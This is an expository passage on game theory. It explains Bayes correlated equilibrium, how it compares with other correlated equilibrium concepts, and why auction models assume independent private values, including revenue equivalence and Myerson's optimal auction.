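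Their extension to several players is called *individual sufficiency*. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) defines it using a *combination* of two information structures, in which each player sees one signal from S¹ and one from S², and each structure's signals keep their original probabilities. The two sets of signals can be correlated in any way, so many combinations exist. S¹ is individually sufficient for S² if there is a combination in which, given each player's own S¹ signal, the state and the other players' S¹ signals do not help predict that player's S² signal.

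This condition is enough to shrink the set of BCEs. Starting from any BCE in which players see S¹, we can show them only S² and have the mediator draw the missing S¹ signals from the combination, then make the same recommendations as before. Ada's new obedience condition for each S² signal is an average of her old ones over her S¹ signals, weighted by the probability of that S² signal given each S¹ signal. Individual sufficiency ensures that these weights don't depend on the state or on Ben's signal, so she still obeys.

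The order depends on what each player knows alone. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ada sees 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss. Ben sees the same number if the state is 0 and the opposite number if it is 1. Together they could work out the state, but neither learns anything about it from their own signal alone. Seeing nothing is therefore individually sufficient for this structure, and the possible outcomes are the same under both. "Ada knows the state and Ben knows nothing" is not individually sufficient for "Ben knows the state and Ada knows nothing", although their pooled knowledge is identical.

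Bergemann and Morris also proved the converse, that S¹ is individually sufficient for S² if, in every basic game, S¹ allows only BCE outcomes that S² also allows. Checking a single game isn't enough. In the investment game, tests of accuracy 0.5 and 0.6 allow the same outcomes, but the first is a coin toss and isn't sufficient for the second. Han and colleagues omit the "every basic game" condition when they restate the result, but their statistical test doesn't need the converse.

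That test concerns what airlines know when they decide which routes to fly. For each route, Han and colleagues consider a major airline with a hub at one end, the other major airlines, and the remaining carriers. They test whether the hub airline knows its rivals' profitability as well as its own, while the rivals know only their own. If it knows at least that much, the observed entry decisions must fall within the BCE set for that information structure. Using data on 1,810 US routes from early 2019, they reject this hypothesis for 2 of 16 types of market under the strictest correction for multiple testing and for 7 under a milder one. All the rejections are in markets that are large or where the hub airline has a strong presence. Failing to reject for the other types is weak evidence that hub airlines know more, since poorly informed airlines' choices can also fall within that smaller set.

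No similar ranking exists for BNE. Under a fixed information structure, better information lets players adapt their actions to more circumstances but also gives them more opportunities to deviate, so it can raise or lower payoffs. BCE removes the first effect because the mediator can already supply any information.

### Shared beliefs and the choice of equilibrium

The theorem assumes that the players and the analyst attach the same probabilities to states and messages. The 55% limit on investment in bad states depends on this assumption. If the firm wrongly believed that "invest" always meant a good state, a mediator could get it to invest in every bad state.

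The theorem also guarantees only that *some* BNE of the expanded game produces a given BCE. Bergemann and Morris illustrate this with two firms. Each gains x = 0.55 if both invest, and a firm that invests alone normally loses 1. In a rare good state, with a probability of, say, 0.01, firm 1 gains 0.55 even if it invests alone. Only firm 1 knows the state. "Both always invest" is an equilibrium without any further information, so it is a BCE. But the same game also has an equilibrium in which firm 1 invests only in the good state and firm 2 never invests.

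A designer who expects the firms to play the worst equilibrium can still ensure some joint investment. She draws a number, which is 1 exactly when the state is good. Each later number is slightly less than 0.55 times as likely as the one before. Most of the time she draws no number and tells both firms so. Firm 1 can recognise 1 but can't distinguish 2 from 3, 4 from 5 and so on. Firm 2 can't distinguish 1 from 2, 3 from 4 and so on. Firm 1 invests when the number is 1. When firm 2 learns that the number is 1 or 2, it gives 1 a probability just above 0.645, so investing is worthwhile. The same reasoning then applies to firm 1 when it learns that the number is 2 or 3, and so on. The probabilities of the numbers are 0.01, 0.0055, 0.003 and so on, which add up to about 0.022. According to arguments by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, no scheme can ensure joint investment with a higher probability.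 The designer can therefore guarantee joint investment only about 2% of the time, whereas the BCE set includes joint investment 100% of the time.

Recommendations alone would not ensure even this much. If the designer replaced every number with "invest", firm 2 would assign the good state a probability of only 0.45, and the equilibrium in which it never invests would remain. Whitmeyer shows that the problem comes from uncertainty about payoffs. When everyone knows the payoffs, a designer who expects the worst equilibrium loses nothing by using recommendations alone. Players can always ignore their messages and play a Nash equilibrium, so no scheme can guarantee her more than the worst Nash equilibrium does, and she can recommend that equilibrium.

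### When players pay for their information

In the theorem, players receive messages at no cost. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) assumes instead that players choose what to learn, that more informative signals cost strictly more, and that players can acquire any signal at some cost. The players' choices must then satisfy obedience and also *separation*, which means that if two recommendations lead a player to different beliefs, no single action can be a best reply to both. Otherwise the player could reduce the cost by not learning which of the two applied.

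In one example, Ann and Bob can each put money in project A, project B or the market. If both fund the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better project and 1 if it is the worse one. In all other cases both get 0. The two projects are equally likely to be the better one. Any rule under which Ann and Bob always make the same choice is obedient. But a rule under which they sometimes both choose the market and sometimes both choose project A violates separation, because funding A is a best reply to both recommendations. When Ann is told to choose the market, Bob is in the market too, so she gets 0 whatever she does.

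Small changes in payoffs can eliminate such cases. If the market pays even slightly less than 0, nobody uses it. Denti and Ravid prove that for *generic* payoffs (all except special cases such as exact ties), outcomes that satisfy both conditions can approximate every BCE arbitrarily closely. The theorem's predictions about behaviour therefore usually still hold when information is costly. This is less reassuring for auctions because their rules create exact ties, such as the payoff of zero from every losing bid in a first-price auction.

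When investors pay for their information, predictions about welfare change even if behaviour doesn't. In the example with a slightly worse market, the lowest average payoff in any BCE is 0.6 per investor, but it falls to 0.5 once information is costly. The worst case is then that the investors always coordinate on the inferior project, which brings each of them 1 before costs. An investor who learned nothing and always funded A would match the other half the time and earn 0.5, so an investor would pay at most 0.5 for information.

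### When play has several stages

Makris and Renou (2021) show in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* that the static definition is too narrow when one player moves after another. In their example, player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a mediator recommends complete strategies at the start, the only BCE is (B, R), since player 1 always does better with B. But if player 2 can observe player 1's choice, (T, L) is an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 knows that choosing B would lead player 2 to choose R.

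A mediator who bases recommendations at each stage on what players have already done can do still better for player 1. The mediator tells player 1 to choose T or B with equal probability, then tells player 2 to choose L if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. After hearing L, player 2 considers T and B equally likely and expects 1 from either action, so he obeys. Player 1 gets 2 for obeying T, instead of 1 for switching to B and facing R, and gets 3 for obeying B. On average, player 1 gets 5/2 and player 2 gets 1. Player 1 can't do better under any information structure, because player 2 can guarantee himself 1 by choosing R. Makris and Renou prove that with this stage-by-stage mediator, the equivalence between BCE and the BNE of all expansions holds again.

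Makris and Renou's result allows extra messages about the past and present, but not about chance events still to come. Suppose a player picks one of two actions, after which a chance event turns out well with probability 1/2 for one action and 1/6 for the other. A message that predicted the event under each action could raise the player's chance of success to 2/3 without changing either action's average success rate. No BCE of the original game can achieve this, because nature draws the event only after the player acts, so the result has to exclude such messages.

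In games where firms meet repeatedly, the static theorem can be applied one period at a time. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) does this for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on current conditions. The players' behaviour determines the value of each future position, and adding these values to current payoffs turns each period into a static game.

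Players may be able to revise their choices even in a single round of play. In Chicken, when the mediator's card reads "both yield", either driver would want to dare after seeing the other yield. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) proposes the stricter *Bayes stable equilibrium*, in which no player wants to change their action after seeing what the others did. The only outcomes it allows in Chicken are those in which one driver dares and the other yields. This condition suits firms that can enter or leave a market once they see who else is there. It suits sealed-bid auctions less well, because a winner may regret bidding so much more than the runner-up but can't take the bid back.

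## How does it differ from other correlated equilibria for games with private information?

BCE is one of several extensions of Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with private information. Each must specify what the mediator knows about the players' signals and the payoff state, and whether a player could gain by misleading the mediator. In *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, Forges (1993) compared existing definitions and showed that they are not equivalent. All are narrower than BCE.

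### A game that needs an informed mediator

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose 0 or 1. The payoff state is "same" or "different" with equal probability, and neither player has any signal. In "same", each earns 1 if their choices match, and in "different", each earns 1 if their choices differ. Otherwise both earn 0. Every pair of choices earns each player 1 in exactly one of the two states, so without further information each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever they do.

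A mediator who knows the state can make them succeed every time. In the state "same", the mediator tosses a coin and recommends 0 to both or 1 to both. In the state "different", the coin decides who hears 0 and who hears 1. Obeying always earns 1, the highest payoff in the game, so both obey. Yet Ada and Ben each hear 0 half the time in either state, so neither learns anything about the state from their own recommendation, though someone who saw both recommendations could work it out.

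In the definitions that Forges compared, the mediator can't do this, because recommendations may depend only on the players' own signals. Bergemann and Morris call this restriction *join feasibility*. Formally, for fixed signals t, σ(a | t, θ) must be the same for every payoff state θ. Ada and Ben have no signals, so a join-feasible mediator can't respond to the state, and their success rate stays at one half. The restriction is even more severe with a single player, such as the firm in the investment example. The firm already knows everything a join-feasible mediator knows, so the mediator can't influence its decision.

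The older definitions describe what players could achieve by sharing their existing information through a mediator. BCE drops join feasibility because it is meant for an analyst who suspects that the players know more than the model includes. Two oil companies, for example, may have sources other than their listed tests, and what those sources report may depend on how much oil is there. If the players' extra information can't depend on the state once their signals are fixed, the proof of the equivalence theorem also shows that the possible outcomes are the join-feasible BCE.

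Join feasibility adds no restriction when the players' signals together determine the payoff state. This is the case in a private-value auction, because each bidder knows their own value and a mediator who knows every signal therefore knows every value.

### Forges's definitions

We can compare the older definitions using a game in which Ada and Ben each privately see 0 or 1, chosen by separate fair coin tosses. They must choose different actions if both see 1 and the same action otherwise. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after the initials of the four people who introduced it. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2016) use it to compare types of equilibrium in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*.

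Without help, the players can always choose 0, which fails only when both saw 1, so they succeed 3/4 of the time. No plan does better, because matching in all three cases that require it would make all four planned actions (one per player and signal) equal, and the players would then fail in the fourth case. A shared lottery over plans doesn't help either, because its success rate is an average of the plans' rates.

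Bergemann and Morris restate five definitions from this literature using join feasibility and a few other conditions. In plain terms:

- In a *Bayesian solution*, the mediator knows both signals and recommends an action to each player, who must be willing to obey. Ada and Ben can succeed every time.
- In a *belief-invariant Bayesian solution*, a recommendation must also tell a player nothing new about the other's signal. Ada and Ben can still succeed every time if a coin toss decides which of the two suitable pairs of actions the mediator recommends.
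- In a *communication equilibrium*, the mediator has to ask the players for their signals. They must be willing to report truthfully and obey, and must not gain by lying and then disobeying. Ada and Ben want the same thing, so they tell the truth and succeed every time.
- In an *agent normal form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator neither knows the signals nor asks. The mediator draws a plan for each player, with an action for each possible signal, and each player sees only the action for the signal they actually have. It is as if Ada received two sealed envelopes and could open only the one marked with her signal. The success rate is at most 3/4.
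- In a *strategic form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator draws plans in the same way but shows each player their whole plan. Again the success rate is at most 3/4.

Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is an agent normal form correlated equilibrium, every agent normal form correlated equilibrium is a belief-invariant Bayesian solution, and every belief-invariant Bayesian solution is a Bayesian solution. Every strategic form correlated equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium, and every communication equilibrium is a Bayesian solution. Forges gave examples showing that no other inclusions hold in general. The Bayesian solutions are the BCE that satisfy join feasibility.

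The CHSH game shows that a communication equilibrium need not be belief-invariant. Suppose the mediator recommends 0 to both players unless both report 1, in which case it recommends 0 to Ada and 1 to Ben. They succeed every time, but when Ben hears 1, he learns that Ada saw 1.

### What players can learn by lying or by seeing the whole plan

When the mediator has to ask players for their private information, a player may lie to hear a recommendation meant for a player with different information. For example, suppose the mediator knows the state but not the result of the firm's test, which is right 80% of the time. The earlier rule that cut investment in good states to 44% then fails. That rule recommends investing only in good states, so a firm with a bad result would claim a good one and never lose money by following the recommendation.

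To remove the temptation to lie, the mediator must make "invest" a less reliable sign of the good state. When a firm reports a good result, the mediator can recommend investing 58% of the time in the good state and 8% of the time in the bad state. A firm with a bad result considers the bad state four times as likely as the good one, so reporting a good result and then following the recommendation would earn it 0.2 × 0.58 × 0.55 − 0.8 × 0.08, or about zero. The lowest possible rate of investment in the good state rises only from 44% to 47%.

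Seeing a whole plan can also give a player information that makes her disobey it. Suppose that in Chicken Ada privately tosses a coin that has no effect on anyone's payoff. With probability 1/3, the mediator tells Ben to dare and plans for Ada to yield on both heads and tails. Otherwise, the mediator tells Ben to yield and chooses separately for heads and for tails whether Ada dares or yields, with equal probability. If Ada sees only the recommendation for the side that came up, she is in the same position as in the original example and obeys. But if she sees a plan to yield on heads and dare on tails, she knows that Ben will yield, so she dares on heads too.

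Here the mediator can solve the problem by giving Ada the same recommendation for both sides, but this isn't always possible. When Bergemann and Morris let the firm choose a small investment as well as a large one, a mediator who must reveal whole plans can achieve strictly less than one who can ask for the test result.

### Which definition is the right one?

The difference depends on how the players communicate, and real situations don't always match one definition. Forges proved that agent normal form correlated equilibrium is the version that extends Aumann's theorem about rational players with a common prior. But Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, knows of no realistic setting in which it arises naturally. Forges also found that the definitions she surveyed become equivalent once the model no longer fixes the players' signals. A mistake in her 1993 article led her to re-examine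 some of the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006).

Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, draws finer distinctions, such as whether messages are random and whether a player's own signal affects the message they receive. With complete information there are only three classes of outcome, those of pure, mixed and correlated equilibria. With private information Milchtaich counts 14 or 15 classes if the mediator knows the signals, and between 15 and 17 if the players report them. A source can "know" the signals without anyone reporting them. For example, a fish wholesaler can learn something from recent weather about each trawler's catch, and therefore about the prices that the crews will accept.

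### Belief invariance and robust predictions

*Belief invariance* also makes sense without join feasibility. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, define it for a mediator who may know the state. Ada's part of the condition is that

Σ σ(a_A, a_B | t_A, t_B, θ), summed over Ben's actions a_B,

depends only on a_A and t_A. Once Ada knows her signal, her recommendation then tells her nothing further about Ben's signal or the state. The mediator's coin toss in the first matching game satisfies this condition. A mediator who always recommended 0 to Ada, and to Ben whichever action suited the state, would also make them succeed every time, but would violate the condition because Ben could infer the state.

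Bergemann and Morris's survey requires only that the recommendation be independent of the other players' signals. In the matching game without signals, every rule would satisfy this condition, including the one that reveals the state to Ben. They describe the idea as players' beliefs about the state not changing, which fits Morris and Ui's condition better.

Physicists call belief-invariant rules *non-signalling* correlations, since neither party can use them to send the other a message. Auletta and colleagues suggest that competing companies could use such rules to coordinate without exposing trade secrets. In the CHSH game, players who measure a pair of entangled particles can win about 85% of the time without telling anyone their signals.

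Belief invariance also matters to analysts who don't have a mediator in mind, because players might already have signals that work like a mediator's messages. In an example from the previous section, Ada and Ben saw numbers that were equal in one state and opposite in the other, though neither number alone was informative. If each plays the number they see, they always succeed in the matching game. An analyst who correctly describes everyone's beliefs about the state, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, could miss these signals. Qingmin Liu showed in 2015 that any game can be split into a belief-invariant mediator and a simpler game, in which a player's different signals always lead to different beliefs of these kinds. The original game's Bayesian Nash equilibria then correspond to the belief-invariant BCE of the simpler game.

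Morris and Ui ask which predictions still hold if the analyst's description is also slightly wrong. They call a belief-invariant BCE *robust* if every nearby game has a belief-invariant BCE close to the original one. A nearby game is one in which players' beliefs are almost as the analyst describes, though their signals may be correlated in ways the analyst doesn't know about.

Their example adds a rare third state to the matching game. In this state Ada always does best by choosing 0, and Ben wants to choose differently from her. Nature draws a number n, which is 0 with a small probability ε, and each later number is slightly less likely than the one before. The rare state occurs at 0, the state "same" at odd numbers and the state "different" at the other even numbers. Ada recognises 0 but can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. Ben can't tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. We can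 now work out their choices in order:

- At 0, Ada chooses 0.
- When Ben learns that n is 0 or 1, he considers 0 slightly more likely, so he chooses 1 to differ from Ada.
- When Ada learns that n is 1 or 2, she considers 1 slightly more likely. The state there is "same" and Ben chooses 1, so she chooses 1.
- When Ben learns that n is 2 or 3, he considers 2 slightly more likely. The state there is "different" and Ada chooses 1, so he chooses 0.

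The pattern repeats every four numbers. In the only equilibrium, Ada and Ben match at every odd number and differ at every even one, so they always succeed, however small ε is. Yet for tiny ε each player is almost exactly as uncertain about the state as in the original game. In every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the original game they succeed only half the time, so none of those equilibria is robust, whereas the belief-invariant BCE in which they always succeed is robust.

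Morris and Ui prove a more general result for games in which a single function measures every player's gain from changing their action, as the shared payoff does here. The belief-invariant BCE that maximise the average of this function are robust as a set. If each player also gains more from raising their action when the others raise theirs, and only one Bayesian Nash equilibrium maximises this average, then that equilibrium is robust. An analyst can therefore ignore hidden correlation in some coordination games, but not in the matching game.

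### Two uses of the same name

Computer scientists often use "Bayes correlated equilibrium" or "Bayesian correlated equilibrium" for a narrower concept than Bergemann and Morris's. Fujii's *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (2023) uses it as a collective name for strategic form correlated equilibria, agent normal form correlated equilibria, communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions. The mediator in these definitions knows at most the players' signals. In "coarse" versions, players decide whether to deviate before they hear a recommendation.

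The difference is easy to miss because notation varies. Bergemann and Morris write t for the signals and θ for the payoff state, while Fujii writes θ for the signals, so a rule that depends on θ is join-feasible in Fujii's papers but not necessarily in Bergemann and Morris's. The incentive condition and the form of the recommendations show which narrower concept an author means. If the condition rules out gains from a false report, the concept is communication equilibrium. If the mediator draws whole strategies, it is one of the two plan-based concepts. If the recommendations depend on the signals and the only condition is obedience, it is the Bayesian solution. In Fujii's model the signals determine all payoffs, so a Bayesian solution is the same as a BCE in which players initially know their signals.

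The choice of concept affects the results. For one class of games with independent signals, Fujii proved in 2025 that every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total welfare. The same paper contains a game in that class with a Bayesian solution that achieves at most 44.1%. Results also depend on what a paper assumes about values. Fujii's 2023 welfare bounds require independent signals and payoffs that don't depend on other players' signals, which in an auction means independent private values. The bounds therefore don't apply to an auction of drilling rights, even though the paper's title refers to Bayes correlated equilibria.

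## Why do auction models so often assume independent private values?

Fujii's welfare bounds are among the many results on auctions that hold only under independent private values. The assumption entered auction theory because it made a hard problem solvable. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) compared the ordinary ascending auction with the *Dutch auction*, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. An ascending auction is easy to analyse because each bidder stays in until the price reaches their value. In a Dutch auction, a bidder can wait for a lower price but may lose the item, so the best time to accept depends on when the others are likely to accept.

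To make the Dutch auction tractable, Vickrey assumed that bidders have independent private values. He compared the auction to a parlour game in which each player draws a card from a separate deck, and the number on the card is what the prize is worth to that player. Everybody knows what is in each deck, but players see only their own cards.

With identical decks and uniform values, Vickrey found the bidding rule derived earlier, (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value. With different decks, he could solve only special cases. In one, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is a fixed number that everyone knows. The Dutch auction then earns more than the ascending auction if the fixed value is above about 0.43 and less if it is below, and the Dutch auction sometimes gives the item to the bidder who values it less.

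By 1981 the assumption was routine. Riley and Samuelson (1981), who studied the seller's best auction, credited it to Vickrey and noted how often others had used it. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solved the same problem independently. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, retell his story of how he settled on his model. In the late 1970s he realised that he could write the seller's problem as a linear program, and he used Northwestern University's mainframe to solve three small examples, each with two buyers and two possible values. In the first two, the buyers' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if the values had been public. In the third, the values were independent, and private information reduced the seller's revenue. Myerson built his theory on the independent case.

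When bidders' values are independent, their private information can be costly to the seller. Suppose Ada and Ben each value an item at 10 or 100, independently and with equal probability. A seller who saw the values would charge the higher one and collect 77.5 on average. A seller who can't see them does best to refuse any price below 100, which brings in 75 on average. Selling for 10 when both values are low would add 2.5 on average, but a bidder with a value of 100 could then claim a value of 10 and win the item for 10 one time in four. To prevent this, the seller would have to offer high-value bidders discounts costing 22.5 on average.

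### One number per bidder

Under independent private values, the only thing that matters about a bidder is a single number, her value. This makes bidding simple in a *second-price auction*, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ada values the item at 0.6 and is bidding against Ben. If she bids 0.5, the result changes only if Ben bids between 0.5 and 0.6, and she then misses a profitable purchase. If she bids 0.7, the result changes only if Ben bids between 0.6 and 0.7, and she then pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 0.6 is therefore best whatever Ben does. Vickrey, who proposed this format for sealed bids, pointed out that it saves bidders the trouble of studying the market and their competitors.

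This argument needs private values but not independence, since Ada's beliefs about Ben play no part in it. Independence helps with the first-price auction, where those beliefs matter, because it makes a given bid equally likely to win whatever Ada's value is. One distribution of rival bids is then enough to work out her best bid for every value, as in Levin's formula. If values were correlated, we would have to recalculate each bid's chance of winning for each value Ada might have.

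### Revenue equivalence

First-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same average revenue under these assumptions. Vickrey showed this for identical, risk-neutral bidders, and Myerson derived a general version, the *revenue equivalence theorem*, from the bidders' incentives.

Let Q(s) be Ada's chance of winning if she bids as someone with value s would in equilibrium, and let P(s) be her average payment, counting the cases where she loses. If her actual value is v, imitating a bidder with value s gives her an average gain of

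v Q(s) − P(s).

Independence ensures that Q(s) and P(s) don't also depend on v. In equilibrium, s = v is her best choice, so her gain is U(v) = v Q(v) − P(v). If v rises slightly, U rises at the rate Q(v), because a small adjustment of s has no first-order effect at the optimum. Adding up these increases from 0 to v gives

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds, and so P(v) = v Q(v) − U(0) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds.

The formula does not include the auction's payment rule. Two auctions therefore produce the same average payments if they always give the item to the same bidder and give a bidder with the lowest possible value the same gain.

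With two bidders and uniform values, Q(v) = v and U(0) = 0, so P(v) = v²/2. Each bidder pays 1/6 on average and the seller receives 1/3, as in the first-price calculation. The same holds for an *all-pay auction*, where the loser also pays their bid. The table shows a bidder with value 0.8.

| Auction | Payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Chance of winning | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
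| First-price | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Second-price | 0.4 on average | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| All-pay | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Bulow and Roberts (1989) explain the first two rows by noting that, on average, a winner pays the expected second-highest value, given that her own is the highest. Vickrey calculated, however, that with n bidders the variance of the price is 2n/(n − 1) times as large in an ascending auction as in a Dutch one, or four times with two bidders. A seller who dislikes risk would therefore prefer the Dutch auction or its sealed-bid equivalent, the first-price auction.

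Revenue equivalence lets an analyst study whichever auction format is easiest. It also implies that a seller who wants to earn more must change who wins or how often the item sells.

### The best auction for the seller

Myerson's next step was to find the allocation that maximises revenue. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, with distribution function F and density f, and that a bidder with value 0 gains nothing. Ada's average payment over all her possible values is

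∫ [v Q(v) − ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds] f(v) dv.

The inner integral includes Q(s) whenever v is above s, which happens with probability 1 − F(s). Changing the order of integration therefore turns the expression into

∫ Q(v) [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)] f(v) dv.

The term in square brackets, c(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), is now called the *virtual value*. The seller's revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner, counting zero when nobody wins. To maximise revenue, the seller should give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keep it if every virtual value is negative.

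The subtracted term measures the revenue the seller gives up to stop bidders from understating their values. If the seller makes it easier for a bidder with value v to win, every bidder with a higher value gains more by pretending to have value v. The seller must then leave these bidders, whose probability is 1 − F(v), a larger gain for reporting their true values.

For uniform values, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so c(v) = 2v − 1, which is positive only when v is above 1/2. The best auction is thus a second-price auction with a *reserve price*, or minimum bid, of 1/2. With two bidders, both values exceed the reserve with probability 1/4, and the price then averages 2/3. Exactly one value exceeds it with probability 1/2, and the price is then 1/2. The seller's average revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. However, the item goes unsold one time in four, although both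 bidders want it and the seller has no use for it.

The auction that maximizes expected revenue can also favour a bidder who values the item less. Suppose Ada's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Ben's is uniform between 0 and 2. A value of v then gives Ada a virtual value of 2v − 1 and Ben one of 2v − 2. If Ada's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, her virtual value is 0.6 and his is 0.4, so Ada wins. She pays 0.7, the lowest value at which she would still have won. Handicapping Ben discourages him from understating a high value.

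These recipes require the virtual value to rise with the value, a condition Myerson called *regularity*. Otherwise a bidder could improve their chances of winning by claiming a lower value. He showed that when regularity fails, the seller should treat bidders in certain ranges of values alike, and he gave a method for finding the ranges.

Myerson didn't need private values for most of his analysis. In his model, learning another bidder's estimate can change a bidder's valuation by an amount that depends only on that estimate, for example because the other bidder may know whether a painting is a copy. He assumed independent estimates until the last pages, where he called independence a strong assumption and constructed an example without it.

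### Beliefs that give the seller nothing to bet on

Independence also rules out side bets that would otherwise be very profitable for the seller. Suppose the auction rules include a side bet in which Ada pays 1 if Ben's value is above 1/2 and receives 1 if it is below. If values are independent and uniform, the bet is worth zero to Ada whatever her own value. The seller therefore can't use it, or any other bet on Ben's value, to tell whether Ada's value is high or low.

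If the values were correlated, Ada's view of the bet would depend on her own value. The seller could then design a bet that is fair to a bidder who really has a low value and a loss for one who pretends to have one. In Myerson's closing example, such bets let the seller collect the bidders' entire value on average, though the seller sometimes pays them. He remarked that the result may seem "a very strange auction". This explains his first two computer runs. In the independent case, every type of bidder has the same beliefs about the others, so the seller has to rely on familiar tools such as reserve prices.

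The familiar auctions also work reasonably well when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Myerson noted that bidders have no reason to lie in his recommended auction even if the seller misjudges the value distributions. In the uniform case, setting the reserve at 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers the seller's average revenue only from 0.417 to 0.408. Mistakes about how much bidders' valuations respond to each other's information are more serious, because they can make lying worthwhile.

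There is some evidence that these auctions do well even when the independence assumption is more than slightly wrong. Brooks and Du cite work showing that similar auctions perform well with affiliated values, a form of positive dependence that Milgrom and Weber studied. They also describe a 2007 result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely about a seller who knows the joint distribution of values, which may be correlated, but not what the bidders believe about each other. For certain regular distributions, there are beliefs under which no auction has higher expected revenue than the best auction in which reporting one's value truthfully is always each bidder's best strategy. The bidders in this worst case don't share a common prior, so the result is less convincing to anyone who requires one.

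### Two meanings of "robust"

Computer scientists and economists often mean different things by a "robust" auction. In *algorithmic mechanism design*, which applies computer science to the design of auctions and similar rules, researchers usually fix the form of the bidders' information and vary the distribution of values. According to Brooks and Du, they most often assume private values, and they usually measure an auction by the smallest ratio between its performance and some benchmark.

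In the uniform example with two bidders, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3, or 80% of the 5/12 that the best auction earns. To apply this measure, a researcher would look for the distribution with the lowest percentage. Adding a third bidder would raise the revenue without a reserve to 1/2, which is more than the best auction earns from two. Albert, Conitzer and colleagues describe competition as a substitute for knowing the distribution, at least for independent and identically distributed bidders, in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*. They add that research on learning the best auction from past data has also mostly assumed independent private values.

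Some work drops independence. *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, by Gravin and Lu, considers a seller with several items and one buyer, so "independent" here refers to the buyer's values for different items. With ten items and ten possible values for each, describing the items separately takes 90 probabilities, while describing their joint distribution takes almost 10 billion. Even checking whether the values are independent is a hard statistical problem. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2017 that if the buyer's value for a set of items is the sum of the values of the individual items, a seller who knows only the separate distributions and plans for the worst joint distribution should sell each item separately. Gravin and Lu extended this to a buyer with a known budget, which the seller should divide among the items in advance. The buyer still knows their own values, so the uncertainty is only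 about the distribution.

*Robustness to information* instead fixes the distribution of payoff states and varies what the bidders know. An auction can perform well by one standard and badly by the other. For two bidders who know their own uniform values, a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 maximizes the seller's average revenue. Suppose instead that each bidder learns only whether their own value is above 0.9. A bidder who learns that it isn't expects the item to be worth 0.45 and doesn't bid. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.417 to about 0.1. With a reserve of 0.45, it would have been about 0.455.

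Robustness to information addresses an objection that Robert Wilson raised in 1987 in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. Wilson thought it reasonable to treat the rules of an auction as *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on, but not one bidder's probabilities about another bidder's preferences. He expected game theory to become more useful as it relied less on common knowledge of such probabilities. Economists call this the *Wilson doctrine* and often summarise it as a demand for "detail-free" rules, which don't depend on facts the designer is unlikely to know.

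Independent private values is the kind of assumption Wilson criticised. In Vickrey's game, every player knows the distribution from which each player's value is drawn, and knows that the others know it too. Second-price auctions avoid part of the problem, since a bidder can bid her value without considering the distribution of her rivals' values. But she still has to know her own value, and the seller needs the distribution to choose the reserve price.

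*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) relaxed these assumptions by allowing many more possible beliefs. Brooks and Du explain that this approach separates a player's *payoff type*, which affects preferences, from their *belief type*, which covers beliefs about others. The set of possible payoff types is still common knowledge. The approach Brooks and Du favour drops this assumption too, so a bidder may know nothing about the item's worth. Their framework allows the example with the 0.9 threshold, which is impossible if bidders always know their values.

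### How realistic is the assumption?

Brooks and Du see no reason to think that independence is realistic, and remark that exactly independent values would be an extraordinary coincidence. Even a slight correlation can change the best auction completely, because once bidders' beliefs depend on their values, a seller who knows those beliefs exactly can often profit from side bets.

Dependence is probably common. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the setting analytically useful but rare in practice, and says that independence is inappropriate whenever resale value matters. Albert and colleagues expect correlation to be the norm in many settings. They point out that in online advertising, two firms that sell similar products receive the same user profile and apply similar formulas to it, so they tend to arrive at similar values.

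Evidence from oil lease auctions shows that bidders respond to what others may know. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter compared firms that owned tracts next to the one for sale with firms that didn't. The neighbours probably knew more about the oil. If the oil has a common value, the other firms should bid less often, make no profit on average, and lose money when the neighbours don't bid, since their absence suggests the tract is poor. The data fit these predictions. Under private values, the other firms would learn nothing from the neighbours' absence about what the tract was worth to them.

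Tests of revenue equivalence are harder to interpret. One early study used a change in the US Forest Service's timber auctions and found slightly higher revenue from sealed bids, but the evidence was weak and later studies found no significant difference. The Academy suggests that the auctions probably didn't meet the model's strict conditions on information. But revenue equivalence also failed in laboratory experiments where the experimenters assigned bidders private values. Correlated information can't explain those failures, which more likely happened because people didn't bid as the equilibrium predicts.

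### Simplicity and portability

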